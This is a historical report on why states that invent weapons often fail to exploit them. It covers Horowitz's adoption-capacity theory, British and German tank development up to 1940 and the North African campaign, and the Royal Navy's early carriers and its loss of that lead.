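# Inventors versus exploiters of new military technologies

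## What it means to invent, adopt and exploit a weapon

A state that builds a new weapon first does not always gain the most from it. Britain built the first tanks and sent them into battle in 1916, but in May and June 1940 Germany used tanks to break the French and British armies, and France fell in six weeks. *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay in The National Interest on military revolutions since the fourteenth century, describes the British and French armoured forces of 1940 as roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, and says both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together, and had built units to do it.

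Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, warned that the United States could repeat with AI the experience of Britain's Royal Navy with the aircraft carrier, which the British invented but other navies learned to use better.

Part of the confusion lies in the word "invention", which blurs four steps:

1. The idea. Somebody describes the weapon and what it might do.
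2. The working device. Somebody builds one that functions.
3. The fielded force. A military buys the device in numbers, trains crews and mechanics, and gives it a place in its units.
4. The use that changes a campaign. Commanders employ the force in a way that alters the result of a connected series of battles.

Different countries can come first at each step, as they did with the submarine. In 1578 an Englishman, William Bourne, described a boat that could travel under water. David Bushnell's *Turtle*, an American vessel, made the first submarine attack on a warship in New York harbour in 1776, but the attack failed. The French navy made much of the early progress towards a practical submarine in the late nineteenth century. In the First World War the German navy used submarines against merchant shipping, with devastating effect.

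In this report, the inventor is the state that first builds a working version of a weapon, whoever had the idea. The exploiter is the state that first uses the weapon on a large enough scale, and with good enough organisation, to change the outcome of a campaign. Who counts as the inventor can depend on what "working" means. America invented the submarine if a hand-cranked boat that failed in its only famous attack counts as working, but France has a better claim if the boat has to be of some use to a navy. Most weapons raise the same problem, so it is best to decide what counts as working before looking at who exploited the weapon. Otherwise, people will tend to choose the standard that makes the more striking story.

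Other writers divide the process similarly. The essay in The National Interest breaks a military revolution into technological change, the development of weapon systems, new ways of operating, and changes in organisation, and treats each as necessary but not sufficient on its own. Horowitz distinguishes only between technological innovation, such as the tank of the First World War, and military innovation, meaning a significant change in how a military organises itself and fights. An example of the latter is the German use of tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft in 1940, now known as blitzkrieg.

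### Adoption-capacity theory

A military that has the device, or could easily get it, can still fail at the later steps. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, offers an explanation that much later work uses or disputes. He argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to absorb the changes in recruiting, training and operations that come with it. He calls this combination adoption capacity.

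Horowitz's unit of analysis is the whole way of fighting, so he counts carrier warfare as an innovation and the carrier itself as only a ship. The distinction matters because the ships and the practice spread in different patterns after 1945, as *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, points out. Researchers therefore have to track the diffusion, or spread, of a technology separately from the diffusion of the way to use it.

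The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* gives the most detailed account outside the book of how Horowitz's theory works. The process begins at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when a state's action first makes the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states then have to respond. They can adopt the innovation, look for a counter to it, ally themselves with the first mover or its enemies, or move towards neutrality.

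Their choice of response depends largely on two quantities. One is financial intensity, the resources that adoption requires. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, such as a ship, bomb or aircraft. Civilian uses lower financial intensity because commercial investors then pay part of the development cost.

The other quantity is organisational capital, and it is harder to pin down. Horowitz describes it as a stockpile of "change assets", the part of military strength that lies in doctrine (a military's agreed and taught way of using its forces), education and training. He reads it from three signs:

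- How broadly the organisation sees its critical task, meaning what it believes it is there to achieve. A broad view makes it easier to take in something new. The US Marines define their job more widely than the US Army does. The evidence here comes from internal documents.
- How much it spends on experiment, especially with ideas that would disrupt its present way of working. The evidence comes from budgets.
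- How old it is, older organisations being more rigid. Age here does not mean years since the founding. Horowitz counts the years since the state last changed its regime or lost a major war, presumably because either shock breaks up the old hierarchy.

Adopting an innovation takes a lot of organisational capital when it changes the organisation's critical task or threatens the people at the top. Horowitz gives the example of an air force's fighter pilots, whose standing depends on the importance of fighters. Battleship admirals were in the same position when the carrier arrived.

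Horowitz quantifies what an innovation requires by using the organisational capital of the state that introduced it. A later state succeeds if its money and organisational capital both exceed the requirement. Otherwise, it can try and fail. The Soviet Union, for example, attempted carrier warfare for decades without mastering it.

Each of the two quantities can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The predictions below follow from two rules: expensive innovations favour states that are already rich, and organisationally demanding ones spread slowly and give the first mover a longer lead.

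| Money required | Organisational change required | Who adopts | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few; most states look for a counter or an ally | Rich states that can also reorganise, for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | States that can pay | The existing great powers, until others find the money | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Flexible organisations, rich or poor | Smaller and nimbler actors, at the expense of rigid ones | Suicide bombing |
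| Low | Low | Almost anyone who wants to | Nobody for long | None in the book |

Battleships, the remaining case in the book, sit in the middle on both counts.

Carriers fit their row well. Submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers, have become far more popular than building a carrier fleet, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly. Nuclear weapons are very expensive at first but do not require a military to change how it works, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. They widened the gap between the major powers and other states. Horowitz also expects the cost of adopting to fall as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience, which allows others to adopt later.

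The third row is the most relevant to the puzzle of 1940, because in these cases a weaker state can overtake a stronger one. The book's own example is suicide bombing by nonstate groups, which costs little but disrupts a group's recruitment and training. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz found that well-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while the younger al-Qaeda did. Blitzkrieg belongs in roughly the same row. In a passage from the book quoted by JJ Sutherland, a management writer who has also covered wars, Horowitz describes it as an innovation that needs disruptive change for a fairly reasonable outlay, and predicts that such innovations "will spread haltingly".

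New technologies are not always disruptive. Horowitz notes in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that the leading powers tend to strengthen their position when a technology helps a military do its existing job better. The same device can be disruptive or not, depending on how it is used. The Royal Navy saw the early carrier as a way to spot targets for battleships, which disrupted nobody, but the carrier threatened the battleship's place in the fleet when treated as a floating airfield with its own striking power.

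### Weak points in the theory

Critics have objected most to the measure of age. The reviewer for the Yale Review of International Studies notes that old organisations may have survived precisely because they are good at adapting. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, argue that size might capture rigidity better. They also found that Horowitz miscalculated the age of terrorist groups by subtracting the founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year scored 23. That error does not affect his measure for states, but the state measure has awkward results too. By 1941 the US Navy had experienced no defeat in a major war and no change of regime since the founding of the republic. On age alone, it should have been among the slowest to adopt carrier warfare, yet it was one of the two navies that made the most of it. Any defence of the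 theory in this case has to rest on experimentation and the breadth of the navy's task.

Gilli and Gilli's other complaint applies equally to states. Under Horowitz's test, a group's failure to adopt counts as evidence that it could not, when it may not have wanted to. South Korea dropped its nuclear programme after the United States extended its protection, not because it lacked capacity. The Yale reviewer cites the opposite case of North Korea, which built the bomb despite being very poor. Horowitz can partly answer these objections, since he expects nuclear weapons to get cheaper with time and claims only that capacity is necessary, not that it explains everything. Still, willingness to spend explains much of what happened in both Korean cases, and his theory takes that willingness as given.

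The argument also risks becoming circular if we say that a state adopted the innovation because it had the organisational capital, then cite the adoption as evidence that it had the capital. Horowitz's three signs are meant to prevent this, but they work only if somebody scores them before looking at the result. He also tends to infer an innovation's requirements from the first mover, which makes prediction even harder because the requirements can't be inferred until some state has mastered the new way of fighting.

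None of this refutes the central idea, but it suggests using the theory as a guide to what to look for in a case (cost, civilian uses, whose job is under threat) and putting less weight on the scores. The theory overlaps with rival explanations of why some militaries innovate, such as defeat in a previous war, because it counts a military's age from zero again after a lost war.

### How long a first-mover advantage lasts

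A first-mover advantage is a military benefit a state gets from fielding a capability before its rivals. It lasts at most until a rival fields an equivalent, a delay called the follower's lag, and a good counter can end it sooner.

In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, Horowitz named three conditions that lengthen the lag: a high cost per unit, great complexity, and a technology that only militaries would build. Stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting, meet all three. Stealth has no commercial market, so no private money goes into copying it, and the United States gained an enormous advantage from being first. Secrecy also helps. Railways, by contrast, let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster than ever before, but merchants wanted to ship goods quickly, so dense networks were built around the world and, as Horowitz notes, no country could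 keep a lasting lead.

The need for deep organisational change should also lengthen the lag, but the record is mixed. Few navies can run a carrier force even now, a century after the first carriers. Blitzkrieg was also organisationally demanding, yet Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States caught up with it in a few years, according to the account in The National Interest. This may be because carriers cost far more, and because the armies that had to learn from Germany were fighting for survival, which overcomes a lot of bureaucratic resistance.

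The same essay argues that leads have been shrinking. Napoleon's opponents needed at least a decade before they could compete with his army, and no power seems to have kept a military revolution to itself for long in the two centuries since. But a short lead can be enough if war comes before rivals catch up. In 1940, for example, France did not have a few years to do so.

### Five questions for every case

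Comparing cases fairly means asking the same things of each, including the ones that spoil the pattern.

1. Who invented it? The answer is a state, and the test is a working version.
2. Who exploited it? Owning the weapon, or even using it in battle, is not enough. Its use has to have changed the outcome of a campaign.
3. By what channel did the technology move? It can travel by trade, as a gift between allies, by capture or by spying, and sometimes a rival simply invents the same thing independently. The know-how may take a different route from the hardware. Horowitz separates direct diffusion, where one group trains another, from indirect diffusion, where one watches and imitates.
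4. How long was the lag? The count runs from fielding to fielding, and the rival's version has to be a real equivalent. A navy that has launched a carrier but cannot yet operate its aircraft in war has not closed the gap.
5. Who won the war? Exploiting a weapon can win a campaign without winning the war, as Germany and Japan both found in the 1940s.

Prussia's victory over France in 1870–71 illustrates these terms. The weapons and tools that mattered most were the railway, the rifle and the telegraph, and Horowitz says in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that the Germans invented none of them. This is a little too sweeping, because a Prussian gunsmith, Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse, designed the breech-loading rifle that the Prussian infantry carried. Prussia was the exploiter because its army was the first to combine the three to move and concentrate forces quickly. The channel for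 the railway was ordinary commerce. The lag in equipment was close to zero, since every country in Europe had access to all three at about the same time. The lag in method was longer, because other armies reorganised along similar lines only after Prussia had shown what the combination could do.

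## Tanks: British invention, German use in 1940

Britain became the first country to use tanks in battle when it sent fewer than fifty into action on the Somme on 15 September 1916. They were meant to cross trenches and flatten barbed wire under machine-gun fire, but many broke down before they reached the German line. The British were still unsure how to arm them. According to Weapons and Warfare's *First World War Battlefield Debut*, Ernest Swinton, who commanded the new tank units, armed half of the first 150 tanks with only machine guns so that they could protect the other half, which also had 57 mm guns, from rushes of German infantry. France developed its own tanks at about the same time and first used them in April 1917.

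Britain quickly fielded more tanks and learned to use them better. At Cambrai on 20 November 1917, about 380 fighting tanks broke into a strongly fortified part of the German line in a day, though German counter-attacks recovered much of the ground within two weeks. At Amiens on 8 August 1918, more than 400 tanks advanced with infantry, aircraft and a carefully timed artillery barrage, and the German army lost about 27,000 men that day. Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, credits the Amiens attack with breaking the German army in the last year of the war.

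Britain both invented the tank and exploited it, at least in its original role of helping infantry through trenches. Tanks were only one part of the Allied method in 1918, and the artillery probably did more. The tanks also wore out fast. About 145 were fit to fight on the second day at Amiens, and six on the fifth. In 1940, Germany exploited a large formation built around tanks, which could break through a front and keep going for days.

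Colonel J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer in the British Tank Corps, had sketched that kind of operation in May 1918. His Plan 1919 called for heavy tanks to break the German front at several points while faster ones drove on to attack the headquarters behind it, an attack he called a "pistol shot to the brain". The plan depended on a new tank, the Medium D, which was supposed to reach twenty miles an hour and might not have been ready in time. Infantry had little to do once the tanks were through. In 1920 the French general Jean-Baptiste Estienne proposed an armoured army of 100,000 men and 4,000 tanks, with armoured vehicles for the infantry and artillery. His proposal was closer to what later worked, but French politicians thought it looked too aggressive.

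### Britain experiments on a small budget

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. From 1928 the ten years in this Ten Year Rule restarted every day, and the cabinet dropped the rule only in 1932. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, by the political scientist Kendrick Kuo (2021), describes the effect on the army. It had 3.5 million men at the armistice, 800,000 a year later and 350,000 a year after that. Its budget estimates fell by another quarter between 1922–23 and 1925–26. Meanwhile the empire it had to police had grown from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter. At times a single experimental medium tank cost more than the army's annual budget for tank experiments.

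Even so, the British ran the most advanced trials of the 1920s. In 1927 they set up the Experimental Mechanized Force, the first fully mechanised brigade in the world. It had a machine-gun battalion, five batteries of artillery and a company of engineers alongside its light and medium tanks. But its vehicles were a mix of tracked and wheeled types, many of them unreliable, and could move together only very slowly. Some officers of the Royal Tank Corps concluded that tanks should operate without the other arms, though they could just as well have decided that those arms needed better vehicles.

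The force did badly in its big exercises. In 1927 it had to seize some high ground, but the opposing infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 a similar opponent, this time with some tanks and armoured cars, fought the force to a standstill. The War Office then broke up the force. The exercises are weaker evidence against tanks than they seem, because their director, Major General Sir John Burnett-Stuart, admitted that he had planned them to show the force's limitations.

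In 1934 the army tried again with a temporary Mobile Force, which joined the army's only tank brigade to infantry and artillery. The commander, George Lindsay, was a tank officer who wanted a mechanised division of all arms. His force had three days to get through a defended line and wreck the supply and command centres behind it. The defending infantry used trucks to get behind the force, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's handling, which ended his influence. Percy Hobart, who commanded the tank brigade and wanted it to operate almost alone, gained from the failure. By 1939 the British armoured division had only one infantry battalion, though four later became the standard.

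### Germany prepares without tanks

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, heavy artillery and poison gas. Pöhlmann, in *Hitler’s Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*, argues that the ban made German officers more interested in tanks, which had not excited them much during the First World War. The army's transport department worked on tanks in secret from the mid-1920s. Troops used dummy tanks on manoeuvres, and German and Soviet personnel trained and tested prototypes at a secret school at Kazan, in the Soviet Union.

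One advantage of the ban was that Germany had no old tanks to build its methods around. Its 1921 manual on the command and combat of combined arms (tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft working together) covered both tanks and close air support, though the army had neither. The manual kept the infiltration tactics of 1918, in which assault troops slipped through weak points and left strongpoints for the troops behind them.

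Historians disagree about how much of the rest came from Britain. Gat, in *British Armour Theory and the Rise of the Panzer Arm*, argues that British theory and practice inspired the creators of the German armoured force. Pöhlmann similarly says that the most important lessons came from foreign writing on tanks, and that by 1928 the German experts had learned enough to start fitting them into their own doctrine. The archives contain a 1931 German survey of British mechanisation that cites the Daily Telegraph, and a 32-page report on the British tank manoeuvres of 1932.

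Johnson (2023), in *Ernst Volckheim, Heinz Guderian, and the Origins of German Armored Doctrine*, instead gives the founding role to Volckheim, one of the few Germans who had commanded a tank in the First World War and the army's leading writer on tanks in the 1920s. These views can mostly be reconciled. The Germans developed their own interest in tanks and their own habit of combining arms, which the 1921 manual already taught. But their early work on tanks was conventional, and the idea of using tanks in large bodies for deep attacks owed a good deal to Britain.

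The memoirs are a poor guide to this history. Basil Liddell Hart, a British officer and military writer who promoted armoured warfare alongside Fuller, got to know captured German generals after 1945 and used their tributes to exaggerate his influence on them. Gat's case does not depend on those tributes because he used German records from between the wars.

Heinz Guderian, the best-known German tank general, similarly described himself as a visionary whom conservative superiors obstructed. In Pöhlmann's account, he never saw a tank attack in the First World War and owed his rise to General Oswald Lutz, the inspector of motor troops, whose chief of staff he became in 1931. He also had an able team and later Hitler's support. The chief of the general staff, Ludwig Beck, whom Guderian cast as his main opponent, had a whole army to build and couldn't think only about tanks.

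The army assembled a test division in the winter of 1934–35 and formally set up three panzer (armoured) divisions on 15 October 1935. Each had nearly 12,000 men. Besides a tank brigade it contained:

- a brigade of motorised infantry
- a regiment of motorised artillery
- battalions for reconnaissance, anti-tank defence and engineering
- supporting units

These divisions were meant to break through the front, attack the enemy's rear and open the way for the rest of the army, with aircraft in close support.

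It would be hard to argue that Germany invented even the armoured division, since other countries had similar units. France formed a light mechanised division in 1934 that closely resembled the German armoured division, but used these divisions for traditional cavalry work such as scouting and screening. The Soviet Union had been experimenting with mechanised units that combined all arms since 1930.

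### May 1940

Weapons and Warfare puts the German force at about 2,600 tanks, of which 1,500 had only machine guns or 20 mm guns. Another article on Weapons and Warfare gives 2,574, including 1,613 of the obsolete Panzer I and II. The Allies had around 4,000 French, British, Belgian and Dutch tanks, most with at least a 37 mm gun. No German tank had armour thicker than 30 mm, compared with 60 mm on the French Char B and 55 mm on the Somua. On these figures, the German tanks were if anything inferior to the Allied ones, rather than roughly equal as The National Interest describes them.

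The British contribution was small. Tank Archives, a history blog, counts 1,002 Mark VI light tanks in the British army in September 1939, which it considers almost useless, and only 79 of the better-armed cruiser tanks. The best British model, the heavily armoured Matilda II, had barely entered production. Aberystwyth University's *From Matildas to MBTs* says the army in France was supposed to get 50 Matilda IIs and received 23. About 18 of them fought near Arras on 21 May and alarmed the German crews so much that Erwin Rommel, then a division commander, had to calm his men in person.

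Germany's advantages were in how its tanks worked with each other and with other forces. The better German tanks had three men in the turret, which left the commander free to look around and give orders. In a French Char B, the commander also had to aim and fire the turret gun. German unit commanders had two-way radios, and the medium tanks could at least receive messages. French regulations allowed radio only when no other means of communication was available, for fear that the enemy would listen in.

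According to HistoryNet's review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the 1940 campaign, the Germans had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French. They usually acted on an order within minutes, while the French needed two or three days. General Maxime Weygand, who took over the French command during the battle, had only one telephone at his headquarters, and its operator went to lunch from noon until two.

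Germany planned to draw the best Allied armies north into Belgium and send most of its armour through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to cross the river Meuse around Sedan. Tanks could not have done this alone. Infantry and engineers had to get across the river first, and dive bombers replaced the heavy artillery that an army would normally have stopped to bring up for a river assault. Jennings adds that three extra truck units with 4,800 tons of supplies kept the lead corps moving all the way to the coast. France formed its heavy armoured divisions after the war began and issued their manual in March 1940. These divisions had too little infantry, artillery and engineering support.

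German command practice also mattered. Under the tradition of Auftragstaktik, a commander set the task and left the method to the officer on the spot. On 14 May, the day after the crossing, Guderian turned west without waiting for the rest of the army. When his superiors told him to halt, he got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and carried on towards the Channel, which his troops reached on 20 May. Rommel switched off his radios during one night advance so that nobody could call him back.

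In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Frieser (2013) argues that the German victory was not inevitable. As HistoryNet's reviewer summarises him, most German staff officers expected another long war of attrition, nobody had planned a "blitzkrieg", and the Ardennes attack was a gamble that a decent Allied performance should have stopped. The Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* objects that luck doesn't favour one side so consistently. The radios were a deliberate choice, and German officers made bold decisions because their army had trained them to.

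Both points seem right. Good training explains why the Germans used their openings so well, but not why the Allies defended the Meuse at Sedan so weakly. In Belgium, some of the best French troops met the panzer divisions head on and stopped them at Gembloux on 14 and 15 May. If Germany had put its main effort there, as its earlier plan intended, the same divisions might have achieved much less. The case for Germany as exploiter is still strong, but its success depended partly on one very good choice of where to attack.

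### Did Britain change too little or too much?

Historians disagree about why Britain lost its lead in tanks. Liddell Hart argued that conservative generals held back a small group of tank visionaries, and his view dominated until the 1980s. The historian Williamson Murray partly agrees and blames, among other things, the cavalry's attachment to its horses. Tank Archives gives a similar account, in which conservatives in the War Office had the armoured force disbanded in 1929 and British tank development then lacked direction for five years.

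Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues nearly the reverse, that innovation can make an army worse, especially when the state has more commitments than it can pay for. The main example in his 2021 paper is Britain, whose army faced a growing empire and a shrinking budget, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers therefore seized on a cheap and radical answer, fast formations almost entirely of tanks, and let older infantry and artillery skills decay. They also explained away the bad results of their own exercises. Germany, in his account, had a smaller gap between commitments and resources and expected to rearm, so it could add tanks to an army that kept its existing strengths.

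Fuller and Liddell Hart made some very radical claims. Liddell Hart wrote in 1924 that the tank would "swallow the infantryman, the field artilleryman, the engineer and signaller". Others read him as a supporter of mechanised infantry, so he may have been inconsistent. The heads of the army were hardly hostile. Field Marshal Sir George Milne, the army's chief from 1926 to 1933, told the experimental force that it was working on "absolutely the right lines".

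Kuo tests his argument on the North African desert war from February 1941, when German armour began to arrive in Libya, to November 1942. He chose it because the British should have done well there. They usually had more tanks, infantry and artillery, their equipment was in his view roughly as good, and they had trained in that desert under Hobart. He leaves out France in 1940 because British tanks played only a small part there, and he stops in November 1942 because American troops landed in North Africa that month.

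| Battle | Date | Result for the British |
|---|---|---|
| Rommel's first offensive | March–May 1941 | Lost Libya except the port of Tobruk |
| Brevity and Battleaxe | May and June 1941 | Failed to reach Tobruk, with heavy tank losses |
| Crusader | November–December 1941 | Relieved Tobruk, again with heavy tank losses |
| Gazala | May–June 1942 | Lost Tobruk and retreated into Egypt |
| First Alamein | July 1942 | Stopped Rommel, but their own counter-attacks failed |
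| Alam Halfa | August–September 1942 | Stopped Rommel again |
| Second Alamein | October–November 1942 | Won, with 13,110 casualties |

In the pattern common to the early defeats, British tanks went looking for German tanks, and the Germans lured them onto anti-tank guns placed well forward. The Germans saved their own tanks for softer targets such as supply columns. British infantry and artillery could have dealt with the guns, but most were left in the rear and had barely practised working with tanks. Infantry divisions also suffered. They had learned to rely on tanks for protection, so in Operation Crusader the British scattered a large tank force to reassure them.

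The British army then went back to older methods. At First Alamein and Alam Halfa it stopped charging and let the Germans advance into the fire of its artillery, anti-tank guns and dug-in tanks. Bernard Montgomery spent the weeks before Second Alamein rehearsing infantry, guns and armour together, and the attack resembled those of 1918, with creeping barrages and short advances to ground that the infantry then held. Montgomery had predicted that the battle would take 10 to 12 days and cause 13,000 casualties. It took 12 days, and the number of casualties was within about a hundred of his forecast.

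The timing of the British improvement favours Kuo's explanation over better equipment. The British already had American Grant tanks, with a 75 mm gun, when they lost badly at Gazala, and they stopped Rommel in July, before the better Sherman arrived for Second Alamein. Equipment still mattered, and the Grants helped a great deal. The Aberystwyth account describes the Crusader, Britain's main cruiser tank in the desert, as unreliable and badly under-gunned. Its two-pounder gun had no explosive shell, so it could do little against a hidden anti-tank gun. A tank with that weakness needs more help from artillery, so poor guns and poor methods made each other worse.

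Geography is a bigger problem for Kuo's account. At Alamein the front ran between the sea and the Qattara Depression, which vehicles could hardly cross, so Rommel had no open flank to go round, and he was very far from his ports. A British army with unchanged methods would probably have done better there than at Gazala. Kuo's account is still credible because officers on both sides gave the same explanation at the time. Rommel remarked that British armoured divisions consisted of armour and nothing else. Field Marshal Sir Claude Auchinleck, who commanded in the Middle East, blamed Gazala partly on the armour's failure to work with infantry and artillery.

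His decision to leave out the British victory over Italy in the winter of 1940–41 is harder to defend. He says the 7th Armoured Division fought only minor skirmishes in it, but in February 1941 the division crossed the desert and cut off the retreating Italian army at Beda Fomm, the most spectacular success of British armour in the early war. An improvised force of armoured cars, infantry and guns first blocked the road. The victory therefore supports his view of combined arms, but it also makes British armour look less hopeless than he suggests.

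Kuo has much thinner evidence for his claim about the cause, that the gap between commitments and money produced the radicalism. A German army of 100,000 men with no tanks, facing France and Poland, also seems to have had a severe mismatch between commitments and resources. Kuo classes it as mild because Germany had one main task and meant to rearm, which is reasonable but easier to see in hindsight. He concedes that the German case does not directly test his theory, so the theory has only one real test here. He also calls British development rushed, which doesn't seem to fit the twelve years between the first experimental force and the war.

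The two explanations may describe different parts of the same army. An armoured division of all arms needed trucks, armoured carriers and artillery that could keep up with tanks, and Britain had too little money for them. It had a promising self-propelled gun, the Birch gun, but Tank Archives reports that the general who took charge of army equipment in 1927 preferred guns towed by tractors. The Royal Air Force would not provide close support and asked the army to stop encouraging its pilots to practise it. Tank officers could expect so little help that they had good reason to plan on fighting alone. Caution elsewhere in the services thus encouraged radicalism in the Tank Corps, and both hurt British performance in the desert.

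### British exports and the Soviet recovery

The War Office's loss of interest after 1929 also led Vickers, Britain's leading tank maker, to turn to foreign buyers. According to Tank Archives, the company's small Carden-Loyd tankettes spread to many armies, and German, Italian and Japanese designers learned from British work. The British army didn't want the Vickers Mark E tank, but the Soviet Union developed it into the T-26, one of its main tanks of the 1930s. The Soviets also used a fast design by the American inventor Walter Christie for their BT tanks. In 1936 a British officer, Giffard Martel, watched the BTs on manoeuvres near Kiev, and Britain then bought a Christie tank as the basis for new cruiser tanks. Britain was by then about five years behind the Soviet Union, which had started out by buying British tanks.

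The Soviet Union had the doctrine too. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and his colleagues developed deep battle, which became official in the Field Regulations of 1936. Infantry, tanks and artillery would first break the enemy's line on a narrow front. Mobile groups would then pass through the gap to attack reserves and headquarters far behind it, while aircraft and parachute troops struck at the same depth. The doctrine was at least as ambitious as anything in Germany, and the Soviets seem to have worked it out largely for themselves. They had built 5,000 armoured vehicles by 1934.

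Stalin then wrecked the army that was supposed to carry it out. His government executed Tukhachevsky in June 1937, and over the next four years it imprisoned or killed at least a fifth of the officer corps, including most commanders of regiments and larger units. Dmitri Pavlov, who had led Soviet tanks in the Spanish Civil War, came home convinced that large mechanised formations would fail, although he had used only about fifty tanks there. In 1939 the army began to break up its large tank formations. That August, Georgi Zhukov, one of Tukhachevsky's best students, used tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft together to encircle a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol in Mongolia. The purge had reached the troops in the Far East late, so their command was still largely intact.

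When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its army staked the whole campaign on a method that had worked in France. Frieser, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, calls France an improvised blitzkrieg that succeeded and Russia a planned one that failed. The Red Army lost enormous numbers of men and tanks, but the Germans outran their supplies and stalled outside Moscow that winter.

Pöhlmann says that the Red Army learned from its defeats, and especially from German armoured doctrine, though some of this must have been relearning what Tukhachevsky had taught. It also had the T-34 and the heavy KV-1, which German guns often failed to stop. In November 1942, two and a half years after Guderian crossed the Meuse, Soviet armour broke through on both sides of Stalingrad and surrounded a German army. After the German attack at Kursk failed in July 1943, Germany could no longer replace its losses,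 and its tanks were used mostly to support the infantry.

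## Aircraft carriers: from the Royal Navy to Japan and the United States

Britain's early lead in aircraft carriers was even clearer than its lead in tanks. France had its own tanks by 1917, but no other navy had a carrier when the First World War ended. The Royal Navy began with HMS *Furious*, a fast warship that in 1917 had a short flight deck in place of its forward gun. Aircraft could take off from it but struggled to land. Squadron Commander Edwin Dunning landed twice in August 1917 and drowned on his third attempt. The navy then added a landing deck at the stern, but the funnel and bridge caused so much turbulence that most landings there ended in crashes.

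*Furious* was still useful for one-way flights. On 19 July 1918 it launched seven Sopwith Camel fighters against the German airship base at Tondern, near the Danish border. Six reached the base and destroyed two Zeppelins in their shed. One pilot drowned, three landed in neutral Denmark, and the others came down in the sea near British ships.

HMS *Argus* solved the landing problem in September 1918 with a full-length flat deck. Lockhart's *Naval Aviation Development in World War II* (2018) calls *Furious* the world's first carrier, but *Argus* has the better claim if a working carrier has to recover its aircraft as well as launch them. Both ships were British, so Britain is the inventor by either definition.

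The British also thought of using carrier aircraft for a surprise torpedo attack on a fleet in harbour more than 20 years before Pearl Harbor. In 1917 Admiral Sir David Beatty, who commanded the main British fleet, proposed a dawn attack on the German fleet by about 120 torpedo planes flying from converted merchant ships. The Admiralty, the navy's headquarters, said it could not spare the ships or aircraft. A squadron of Sopwith Cuckoo torpedo planes did join *Argus* in October 1918, but the war ended before they could attack.

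### Britain teaches two other navies

Britain gave its wartime ally, the US Navy, its first knowledge of carriers. In late 1917, it sent the Americans the design for what became HMS *Hermes*, Britain's first purpose-built carrier, according to van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997). A British naval architect, Stanley Goodall, also worked in the US Navy's design office in Washington in 1918. The first American carrier, USS *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922. It vaguely resembled *Argus* and had no major technical improvements on British designs, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*.

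By then the two navies had stopped sharing information, which may have been lucky for the Americans. The next British carriers had two hangars, one above the other, and a small second flight deck at the bow so that aircraft could take off from both levels. This arrangement worked badly, and Wildenberg (2004), in *Midway*, thinks the US Navy might have copied it if the two navies had been in closer contact. The Americans instead gave their first large carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, a single flight deck.

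Japan learned from Britain more directly. It already had British help with its first carrier, *Hosho*, and in 1921 it asked for a full naval air mission. The Admiralty did not want to give Japan unrestricted access to British technology, and the government refused several times. It eventually agreed to send an unofficial, civilian mission, partly in the hope of selling aircraft. William Forbes-Sempill, a former Royal Air Force officer, led about 30 instructors and support staff, who stayed for 18 months. They brought more than a hundred aircraft of twenty types and plans of *Argus* and *Hermes*. They taught torpedo bombing and carrier takeoffs and landings.

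Japan also seems to have adopted a British mistake. Its first two large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had several flight decks, and the navy had to rebuild both with single decks in the mid-1930s. Wildenberg suspects that members of the Sempill Mission passed on the idea, though he admits he is guessing from the dates and the similar designs.

Sempill kept passing British aviation secrets to Japan for about twenty years. British intelligence found out in the 1920s, but the government never prosecuted him. The open mission probably helped Japan more than the spying did, because it trained people who then trained others. By the late 1930s Japan was also building better carrier aircraft than Britain, so British secrets were less useful to it.

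### Why the Royal Navy fell behind

On 1 April 1918 Britain merged its army and naval air services into the Royal Air Force (RAF), the first large independent air force. The Admiralty was busy with German submarines and hardly objected. The navy's pilots moved to the new service, where promotion depended on belief in strategic bombing, which meant attacking an enemy's cities and industry. In 1924 Britain created what became the Fleet Air Arm for aircraft at sea, but the RAF still oversaw their design and production under what Tsukamoto's *Naval Air Operation* calls "dual control". The navy did not get full control back until May 1939, four months before the Second World War.

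The merger removed the officers who might have argued for carriers inside the navy. Tritten (1994) notes in *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* that no naval officer commanded even a flight, a small group of aircraft, in the Fleet Air Arm until 1927. The RAF did not want to spend its limited money on naval aircraft, and it opposed larger carriers because they would need more of them. The aircraft also suffered, partly because the navy required a second crewman in its fighters to navigate, which made them slower. Its main torpedo plane in 1940, the Swordfish, was still a biplane.

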